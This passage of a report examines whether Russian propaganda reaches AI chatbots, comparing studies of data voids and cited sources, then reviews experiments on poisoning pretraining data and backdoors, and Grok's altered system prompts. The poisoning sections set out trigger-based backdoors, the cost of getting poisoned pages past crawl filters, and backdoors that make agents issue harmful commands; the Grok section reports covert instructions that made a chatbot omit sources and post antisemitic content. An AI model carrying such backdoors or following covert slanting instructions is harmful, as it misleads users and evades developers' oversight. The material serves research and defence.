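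The 416 answers come from only 13 questions, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably. The study is still a fair check on NewsGuard because five of the questions came from NewsGuard's own report.

The British think tank Demos tested how chatbots handle claims from one source of propaganda, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded it, and the European Union has sanctioned it. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian article about the research, reports that Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models in July 2026. About one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31% used them without naming the source, and 52% rebutted them. The failure rate was about 17% if only the first group counts as failures, or 48% if the second does too.

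### Asking about things that no one else reports

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a research organisation, chose questions that were about as hard as possible. It looked for claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and the mainstream press ignored, and put questions about these "data voids" to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and to Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

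One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. A careful journalist would arguably write the same, but the answer still counts towards the 70%. When the researchers asked Mistral the question eight times, its answers ranged from reporting no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

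The models differed more in how they presented the claims. Claude stated them as true in 28% of the answers that repeated them, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all the answers in the test. Claude cast doubt on or contradicted the claims in 60% of the answers that repeated them, compared with 20% for Mistral.

### Counting sources instead of falsehoods

Other researchers checked which websites the chatbots cited. Citations are easier to score consistently, but a chatbot can cite a propaganda outlet in an accurate answer or give a wrong answer without citing anything.

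*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD investigation, collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the answers. The rate rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two of the links led to the Pravda network. Results differed little among the five languages, but the test did not include Russian.

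FDD, a Washington think tank, got a much higher figure, partly because it used a much broader definition. It asked three chatbots about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan and found "state-aligned" media in 57% of answers. Al Jazeera, which is funded mainly by Qatar's government, appeared 52% of the time, so the 57% figure is weak evidence about Russia. But the chatbots cited Pravda or TASS in response to 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine.

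The largest study of the sources chatbots cite covered the Latvian parliamentary election of 2026. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 4.0% of answers in Latvian, 9.8% in English and 34.6% in Russian. The answers were generally factual but rarely mentioned a source's links to a state. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to these sources.

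In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, an article about their paper in the journal PNAS, Greene and Shapiro (2026) say that earlier studies used too few questions and did not adequately explain how they chose them. Their system generated 6,000 questions, some based on documented Kremlin propaganda and others on ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for the news-based questions. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's perspective also challenged it.

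NewsGuard's later work is also more encouraging. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that NewsGuard ran with the American broadcaster NPR, using false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots may have improved since March 2025, but the two tests used different claims, so comparing them can't show how much.

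| Study | Answers | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 from ten chatbots | 15 false claims, in innocent, leading and malicious wording | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | 13 questions in English about Russian disinformation | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 from four chatbots | Ukraine, in five languages other than Russian | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
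| Demos, July 2026, as reported by InternetUA | 3,000 from five models | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 from two models | Claims in data voids | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 18,263 from four assistants | Latvian election | Citing a hostile-state source | 4.0% in Latvian, 9.8% in English, 34.6% in Russian |
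| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 from five models | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### How the results can all be right

A chatbot can fail most of the time on data voids and still have a low overall failure rate, because most questions are about subjects with plenty of reliable sources. In the following illustration, a chatbot repeats a false claim in 70% of answers about data voids, as in GDI's test, and in 1% of all other answers. The 1% is invented. If 5% of questions fall into data voids, the overall rate is

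0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 1% = 4.45%,

or about 4.5%. The table shows how the overall rate changes if the chatbot stays the same and only the mix of questions changes.

| Illustrative share of questions in data voids | Overall rate of repeated claims |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 4.5% |
| 13% | 10% |
| 47% | 33% |
| 100% | 70% |

A single hypothetical chatbot can therefore produce all the headline figures for false claims. NewsGuard's malicious prompts also raised its rate, so it doesn't follow that 47% of its questions were about data voids.

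If the illustration counted only claims stated as true, the 70% would fall to about 20% for Claude, and the overall rate with 5% of questions in data voids would fall from 4.5% to 2%.

The mix of questions can't explain the whole difference. Ten of the 13 questions in Alyukov and colleagues' study were about obscure, very specific claims. If the chatbots had repeated those claims 70% of the time, the overall rate would have been more than 50%, rather than 5%. Some of the difference must come from the study's stricter rule, which counted only answers that confirmed a claim. Some may also come from timing. Alyukov and colleagues borrowed five questions from NewsGuard seven weeks after it had published its debunkings, so the chatbots could find them. GDI's questions were about claims that the mainstream press had not covered, so there were few debunkings to find.

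The most useful missing number is the share of real questions that fall into data voids. If it's 1%, a typical user will seldom see this propaganda, but the share could be far higher for someone following the war village by village. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would help to measure it.

### Grooming, data voids or ordinary state media

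The studies don't support the claim that the Pravda network groomed chatbots broadly. Broad grooming should make the network's claims appear in answers to many kinds of questions about the war, but Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda almost entirely in answers to questions that closely matched very specific Pravda stories. Greene and Shapiro found that the models sometimes cited the network but cited reliable news sources far more often.

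Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. But the two explanations overlap, because a propagandist trying to influence retrieval would do best to publish claims that nobody else has covered. That would produce the pattern the researchers observed, with few citations overall and many on obscure subjects. They acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially. Their evidence counts strongly against a general effect on what chatbots say about the war, but much less against a narrow effect on particular stories.

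The network's volume seems less impressive given the importance of data voids. The journalist who invented a hot dog contest needed only one page, and a thousand copies of an article about Volnoye may add little to the first. Publishing millions of articles could still help by covering more possible questions if the operators can't predict what people will ask.

Neither explanation fits the Latvian results. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where there was no void to fill, and nearly all were openly run state media and institutions rather than Pravda sites. The rate did not rise as the election approached, although one might expect a rise if someone had been running a campaign to influence the vote. In a comparison with the Swedish election, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited such sources, so the pattern is not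 peculiar to Latvia.

A simpler explanation is that a chatbot answering in Russian searches for pages in Russian, and Russian state organisations publish a large share of them. The paper attributes the higher rate in Latvia to its Russian-language media, which reflect a long effort by Moscow to influence Russian speakers abroad. So the Russian government shaped these answers mostly through decades of ordinary broadcasting and publishing, and did not need a covert network aimed at AI.

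Propaganda often reaches chatbots through third parties, so studies that count only known Russian domains miss some of it and may understate the role of covert campaigns. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, and Grok citing posts by pro-Russian influencers. Demos also drew attention to propagandists who place false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to retrieve.

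Current evidence suggests that most of the Russian sources chatbots cite are openly state-run media, and that data voids account for many of the false claims chatbots repeat. The Pravda network probably makes a small contribution through retrieval. Its effect through pretraining is unknown, because DFRLab's model was too old to have been trained on most of the articles. Researchers could measure this effect by testing newer models, with web search switched off, on claims that spread mainly through the network, and comparing models from before and after Common Crawl began archiving the sites in bulk. Experiments on deliberate poisoning, described in the next section, suggest that even a small share of the training data can sometimes affect a model.

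### What exclusion lists can and can't do

The obvious remedy is an exclusion list, which stops a chatbot from retrieving pages from certain websites. It suits the Pravda network best, because those sites only copy other people's material and excluding them loses almost nothing. Listing the main Russian state outlets could also remove many of the citations that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues counted. This seems technically feasible, since Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains at all, though the reason could be Google's search ranking rather than a list.

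Blocking a source doesn't necessarily keep its claims out of a chatbot's answers. GDI gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites and compared 34 answers with matching ones from before. Listed sites appeared in 30 of the original answers and one of the new ones. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, with 10 in one set and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result fits NewsGuard's warning that a chatbot blocked from a Pravda page may find the same story at its original source, and that the network keeps adding new domains.

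A larger test suggests that lists of propaganda sites miss most of the relevant material. For Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues' *SWARM* (2026), trained annotators read 2,183 pages returned by four search engines in nine languages, and judged whether each supported a particular pro-Kremlin narrative. They found 388 that did. A list that combined four public collections of propaganda sites flagged only 35% of these. Of the 251 pages it missed, 69% were on the websites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. Only 43% of all the pages the list flagged supported the narrative.

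A well-maintained list would probably do better today than these figures suggest. The searches date from January 2024, when some of the collections were already several years old. Tonneau and colleagues studied search results, and a chatbot may choose different pages.

More basically, a page can support a Kremlin narrative without spreading a falsehood. One page the list missed was a commentary in the German newspaper taz, which argued that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and had harmed Europe instead. The Kremlin promotes that view, but a European economist can hold it honestly. The annotators agreed only moderately about which pages supported a narrative. A developer that blocked every page that did so would be censoring a political debate, so the list's failure to catch such pages is partly a strength.

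Judging each page by its content works better than judging it by its source, but not well enough to delete pages automatically. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 69% of the supporting pages, but 27% of the pages it flagged were flagged by mistake.

Exclusion also removes information that users may need. Somebody who asks what the Russian defence ministry said about Volnoye should get an answer, and TASS is a good source for it. Maristany de las Casas proposes labelling such sources instead of blacklisting them, so that an answer citing one would say who owns it. In a data void, the chatbot could add that it found no independent report of the claim, as Claude did when asked about Volnoye. Labels would address the problem in Latvia more directly than a ban, because the answers there were mostly accurate and their main omission was the sources' links to the state.

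Someone still has to decide which outlets belong to a state before they can be labelled, and chatbots can't do this reliably. When FDD asked Claude to pick out the state-aligned outlets from a list, it missed Iran's Press TV. People also disagree about which outlets to include. FDD left the BBC off its list, citing its editorial independence, but included Al Jazeera. A developer that adopted FDD's list would have labelled the source of more than half the answers in FDD's test.

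## Experiments on poisoning training data

The Pravda network has published millions of articles without clearly changing what chatbots say about the war in Ukraine. In laboratory experiments, researchers have changed models with far fewer documents. In the best-known experiment, from October 2025, about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden fault that appears only after a particular phrase, even in the largest model tested. But planting such a fault is much easier than changing the answer to a question that many people ask.

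### How a few documents can change a model

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document. After each prediction, a program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. One adjustment makes almost no difference, but many in the same direction add up, unless training on other documents reverses them.

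Suppose 250 training documents contain an invented word followed by nonsense. The model can learn that nonsense follows the word because the word appears nowhere else. If 250 documents instead claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all the pages that correctly name Canberra counteract them.

The invented word triggers a backdoor. The false claim about Sydney needs no trigger and affects everyone who asks about the subject. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of attack belief manipulation. It suits a propagandist or a seller better than a backdoor does, because ordinary users never type an invented word. An attacker with a backdoor has to get the trigger into the conversation, for instance through a web page that the chatbot retrieves. The attacker could then make the chatbot useless or make it leak private information, but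 a backdoor would be an indirect way to win votes.

### Early estimates of the cost

Researchers first asked how much of a dataset an attacker could afford to control. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten datasets that list the web addresses of pictures instead of storing them. Some of the domain names in those addresses had expired, so a stranger could have bought them and changed the pictures that later users downloaded. A buyer could have controlled 0.01% of either of two very large datasets for $60, or at least 0.02% of any of the ten for $1,000.

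These datasets matter more for image models than for chatbots, but Carlini and colleagues found a related weakness in copies of Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. If a page is copied before editors remove a false edit, the edit stays in the copy. The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. After they alerted the maintainers of the ten datasets, six added checks that reveal whether a file has changed.

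*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in the Pile, a popular open dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models repeated medical errors more often. In a collection of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million, in most of their experiments. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, the work grows with the size of the dataset.

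### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was thus trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text.

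The documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor is fairly harmless, and researchers can measure it without first putting a model through post-training. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the results. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 documents, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger, but the backdoor failed with 100 documents.

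A larger model is trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example, so the two effects could have cancelled out. To check, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor began working after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time, so dilution had little effect. The team ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

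The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. In later training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to trigger the switch in over 80% of tests, whether the training set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

### Why a fixed number matters

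The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

Among the largest model's 260 billion tokens, their share was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. The table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had required that higher share.

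| Tokens in the training data | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 15 trillion (illustrative) | 0.0000028% | about 310,000 |

When an attack needs a fixed number of documents, the growth of training data helps the attacker, because a developer that collects more of the web gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. That growth would protect the largest models if the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data instead. However, the case in the last row of the table is nearly 60 times larger than anything the team tested, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

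The rule also applies only to specific learned behaviours. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a model responded smoothly to poison, a would normally be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they explain by the influence of rare examples in the data. Either way, this kind of damage depends on the share, so 250 documents that can plant a backdoor in a huge collection would hardly affect the model's general quality.

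The number of poisoned examples needed also varies between models. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers trained existing models to answer a user named Michael in German. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. It also needed the clean examples. When trained on poisoned examples alone, even 100,000 of them, it showed the behaviour in at most 4% of tests.

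With 500 poisoned examples, adding enough clean ones weakened the effect. With 1,500, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, however many clean examples the researchers added, up to 400,000. A developer therefore can't rely on adding clean data to counteract poisoning, although it may work when the number of poisoned examples is close to the minimum needed.

### Getting into the training data

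Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, whereas an outsider has to publish them and hope that a developer collects and keeps them. The Independent quotes two Turing Institute researchers who thought it would be "relatively easy" to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. It is much harder to keep such articles online and get them past a developer's filters.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the losses for comments on ordinary websites. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. About 72% of the simulated comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

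0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Automated spam can reach that many pages, but a campaign that large might well attract attention. The estimate depends on one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. The same researchers found that online adverts didn't work for text poisoning, because the crawler's copies of pages didn't include them.

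Filters may be worse at catching propaganda than at catching gibberish. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In the researchers' tests, this removed the signal from nonsense attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims that favoured one company over another. A paragraph praising a company looks like normal writing, so the rewriting model tends to keep it.

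Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was already access to the training data, not the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The company also considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to choose a text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring customers, but its point about timing is sound. But inspecting later helps only if the developer looks for the right thing, and a backdoored model can do as well as a clean one on standard tests.

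### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

Souly and colleagues did not put the models from their main experiment through post-training, so their result does not establish that a finished chatbot would keep the backdoor. They did try to remove the German backdoor, by training the poisoned models on examples of German questions answered in English. The backdoor almost disappeared from an open-weight model with 6.9 billion weights. In GPT-3.5, about 100 examples reduced its success rate to below 30%. But these examples targeted the behaviour the team had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't prepare such precise ones.

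Zhang and colleagues used more general post-training for helpfulness and safety, on models with up to 7 billion weights. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. One made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat private instructions, and one changed its preferences and factual beliefs. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model fulfil dangerous requests, had no measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor still worked when only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned.

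In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that carry out commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and kept every later stage of training clean. They tested two kinds of trigger. With the more effective one, the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command.

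This is good evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't reliably remove the effects of poisoning, but weaker evidence that 250 documents would be enough, because 0.1% of the data came to about 500,000 documents. The team also tried 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in Souly and colleagues' study, with the less effective trigger. The harmful command then appeared for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full amount. Even 1.4% could matter if the command gives an attacker control of a computer, but an attack on public opinion would have to work far more often.

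The success rate rose with model size, but all three models were trained on the same amount of text. Larger models may therefore be better at retaining rare training material through post-training, but the experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant when the training data grows along with the model. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test this.

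Bowen and colleagues found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from poisoned examples faster than smaller ones. They tested models with up to 72 billion weights, adding the poisoned examples during further training of existing models. Outsiders can seldom tamper with that stage unless a developer lets customers retrain its model or takes examples from contractors.

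### Changing a preference

Another experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* used no trigger, and is the most relevant one for sellers and propagandists. The researchers trained five small models on text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A score of 50% would mean no preference. The largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, scored 52.5% without any poison.

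| Poisoned share of training data | Rise in preference before post-training | Rise after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

This model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest share of poisoned text was some 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount that reliably planted a backdoor in the 250-document study. In this experiment, it produced a moderate preference, most of which disappeared after post-training on clean conversations. There were only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, so a remaining shift of two or three points could be noise.

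Post-training also removed more of the preference from larger models. At the highest share of poison, about 40% of the effect survived in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors. Both results may be right, since post-training data includes many ordinary questions but almost none that contain a particular trigger. All of these models are small, though, so the trends may not hold in commercial chatbots.

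Zhang and colleagues had found a more lasting effect. They used 50 comparisons of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 of facts, such as the lengths of the Nile and the Yangtze. After post-training, their poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers, including the false ones. But they had poisoned 0.1% of the data. Like the later study, theirs compared the likelihood of prepared sentences and did not measure how often a chatbot would recommend the favoured product to someone asking for advice.

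Models can also learn to contradict simple facts. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued a model's pretraining on false statements until it answered that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The answers changed abruptly, and some facts were easier to overwrite than others after the same exposure. When all of the extra text was poisoned, a shift appeared after roughly 100,000 tokens. That is a small amount, but no honest text was mixed in, as in the earlier experiment with 6,400 state-scripted articles.

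### What this means for political poisoning

The 250-document result is therefore weak evidence that an outsider could change what a chatbot tells everyone about a president or a war. Suppose someone publishes 250 false documents about a village that appears in 50 honest ones. The false documents would make up 83% of the documents about the village. For a president who appears in a million honest documents, they would make up 0.025%. Models don't simply count documents, but the comparison shows how much more honest text an attacker has to overcome when the subject is widely covered.

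The same imbalance exists in medicine. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, common terms relating to depression, strokes and blood pressure appear most often in the Pile, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. A false claim about an obscure drug should therefore be easier to plant than one about high blood pressure. In politics, the easier targets would be minor officials, little-known dissidents and local events.

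*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* warns that languages with little text online are also more exposed to poisoning, because an attacker can supply a larger share of the training text in those languages.

The Pravda network offers a rough check on whether 250 documents are enough to change any belief. Common Crawl contains about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site, 160 times as many. If 250 were enough, the network should have broadly shifted chatbots' answers by now, and researchers haven't found such a shift. The check is imperfect because most of their studies measured retrieval more than pretraining, and because nobody designed the network's articles in a laboratory to change a model.

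A censor could still use a backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* mentions an attacker who makes a model produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appears, so that users can't get help with that topic. The phrase would have to be one that people actually type, such as the name of a banned organisation, and honest text about the organisation would then compete with the poison in the training data. Users would also notice gibberish much sooner than a slanted answer, and the developer could filter it out while looking for the cause.

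For most propagandists, retrieval is an easier target than pretraining data. The hot dog hoax worked within a day. Someone who poisons pretraining data has to wait for the next model without knowing whether the text was included, although a successful change would last longer.

Researchers could measure the political risk more directly by varying the number of honest documents as well as the number of false ones, then putting the models through full post-training. They could also compare an obscure claim with a famous one. A government that controls its press can remove honest documents as well as add its own, and such an experiment should account for that advantage.

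## Grok's altered instructions and the risk of intrusion

Poisoning training data is slow and uncertain, but someone who can edit a chatbot's system prompt can change its answers within minutes. The best-documented examples concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside his social network, X. In 2025, altered instructions led Grok to shield Musk from criticism and then to promote a racial conspiracy theory. Altered instructions also preceded a later night of antisemitic posts. Nearly everything known about the causes comes from xAI, which had an interest in how the incidents were explained.

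### February: sources about Musk and Trump

In February 2025 an X user posted screenshots of the instructions behind Grok 3, xAI's new model. According to VentureBeat, one line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok could still discuss both men, but someone who asked who spreads misinformation would have got an answer that left out two likely names without indicating the omission.

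Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real, which matters because chatbots sometimes invent instructions when people ask about them. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and said this person had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the block as brief.

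If Babuschkin's account is right, a single employee could change Grok's answers for everyone without a second person's approval. In that case, the problem was xAI's controls more than the employee's previous job.

### May: "white genocide"

On 14 May Grok spent several hours posting about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white South Africans are victims of an organised campaign of killing. It raised the subject in replies to people who had asked about other things. Two days later xAI attributed the posts to an "unauthorised modification" of the prompt used by the version of Grok that replies on X. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies and values. It did not name the person responsible.

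Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had a review process for prompt changes by then, and that whoever made this one got around it. The replies were so out of place that people could tell something was wrong without seeing the prompt. If Grok had made the same claim only when asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer.

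That month, Grok also cast doubt on the accepted death toll of the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was the cause.

### July: two sets of changes

The July incident is harder to reconstruct because xAI changed Grok's instructions twice within a few days.

Over the 4 July weekend the company added lines to Grok's prompt, which it had been publishing since May. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports another instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

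At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that supplies Grok's instructions on X restored old instructions that xAI had abandoned, according to the company's own account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the old instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to take account of a post's tone and language. xAI said the update made Grok draw on users' posts even when they contained extremist views. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, and a Turkish court ordered some of its other posts blocked the same week. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X after 16 hours, at about 3 p.m. the next day, but people could still talk to Grok in private.

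Musk and xAI gave three explanations within days. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later blamed the revived instructions. On 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative, Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model. These explanations are compatible, since a model that has learned from hateful text and is instructed to match the tone of a post would probably go along with an extremist.

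None of them establishes how much the lines added over the holiday weekend contributed to the antisemitic posts, which followed both changes. The Decoder reported that xAI also reversed the "politically incorrect" line. The company may have thought the line had done harm, or it may only have been removing anything suspicious during the scandal.

| 2025 | What changed | Whom or what xAI blamed | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
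|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Grok was to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | An employee who had come from OpenAI and acted without approval | A user's screenshots of the prompt | Briefly, until users objected |
| May | Grok was to give a set response on a political topic | An unnamed person who got around the review process | Irrelevant replies about South Africa | Several hours |
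| July | A code update revived old instructions, days after xAI added new lines to the public prompt | The code update | Antisemitic posts | 16 hours for the code update |

Grok has caused other scandals since, including the sexualised images that led India's IT ministry to intervene in January 2026. But the ministry's complaint was about what users could get Grok to do, not about an instruction somebody had slipped into its prompt.

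### Why the system prompt is a cheap target

A single edit to the system prompt affects every user at once and requires no retraining and hardly any skill. Making the same change through post-training would require example conversations, computing time and usually a round of tests, and more people would have a chance to ask what the change was for.

Sixteen hours is long enough to matter. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users opened it only once a week, at times spread evenly over the week, a bad instruction that lasted 16 hours would be present in conversations with

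1.2 billion × 16 ÷ 168 ≈ 114 million people.

Most users would be asking about something unrelated to the instruction. Grok has a smaller audience, but its replies on X are public, so one bad answer can reach many readers.

The method has limits because an instruction competes with everything the model learned in training. The user who exposed the February line also briefly got Grok to bypass it and criticise both men in crude, clear language. Platformer points to many cases in which Grok contradicted Musk on subjects such as immigration. Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, without success.

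Someone who altered a chatbot's instructions carefully might be harder to detect than the Grok cases suggest, since those came to light because the instructions were crude or because a user managed to read them. Participants in an experiment by Velez and colleagues kept trusting a chatbot that had a covert political instruction in its system prompt. The instruction barely changed their opinions, but someone who only wanted the chatbot to leave out a fact wouldn't need to persuade anybody.

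### Did xAI's remedies work?

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and a 24-hour team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. The July incident happened less than two months later.

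Publishing Grok's prompt made xAI's choices easier to trace. Reporters could quote the line about politically incorrect claims within days, whereas in February the public had relied on one user's screenshots. But readers could only comment on the new lines, not stop them. The instructions that xAI blamed for the worst posts came in through other code, so anyone reading the published prompt that night would probably have missed them.

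Publishing a prompt also doesn't prove that it is the one in use. xAI could run a different text, add a paragraph for users in one country, or change the prompt for an afternoon without updating the file on GitHub. A prompt that a user extracts from the live chatbot is more direct evidence because it comes from the running system, but the chatbot may garble it or make it up. A match between the two would be reassuring for that conversation, but it wouldn't rule out different instructions for other people.

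Even a complete and genuine prompt covers only one stage of the system. A developer could publish an unbiased prompt and still put its preferences into post-training, the output filter or the choice of pages that the chatbot retrieves. Readers also cannot tell from the prompt who asked for a line or why.

xAI's review of changes to Grok has a poor record. In February an employee apparently needed no approval, and in May somebody evaded the process. xAI presented the July update as a mistake rather than an unauthorised act, so it may well have passed whatever review applied to it. Reviewers who read a change to the code wouldn't necessarily see the full set of instructions the model would receive. They would have been more likely to catch the problem by testing the updated chatbot on a few hostile posts before release.

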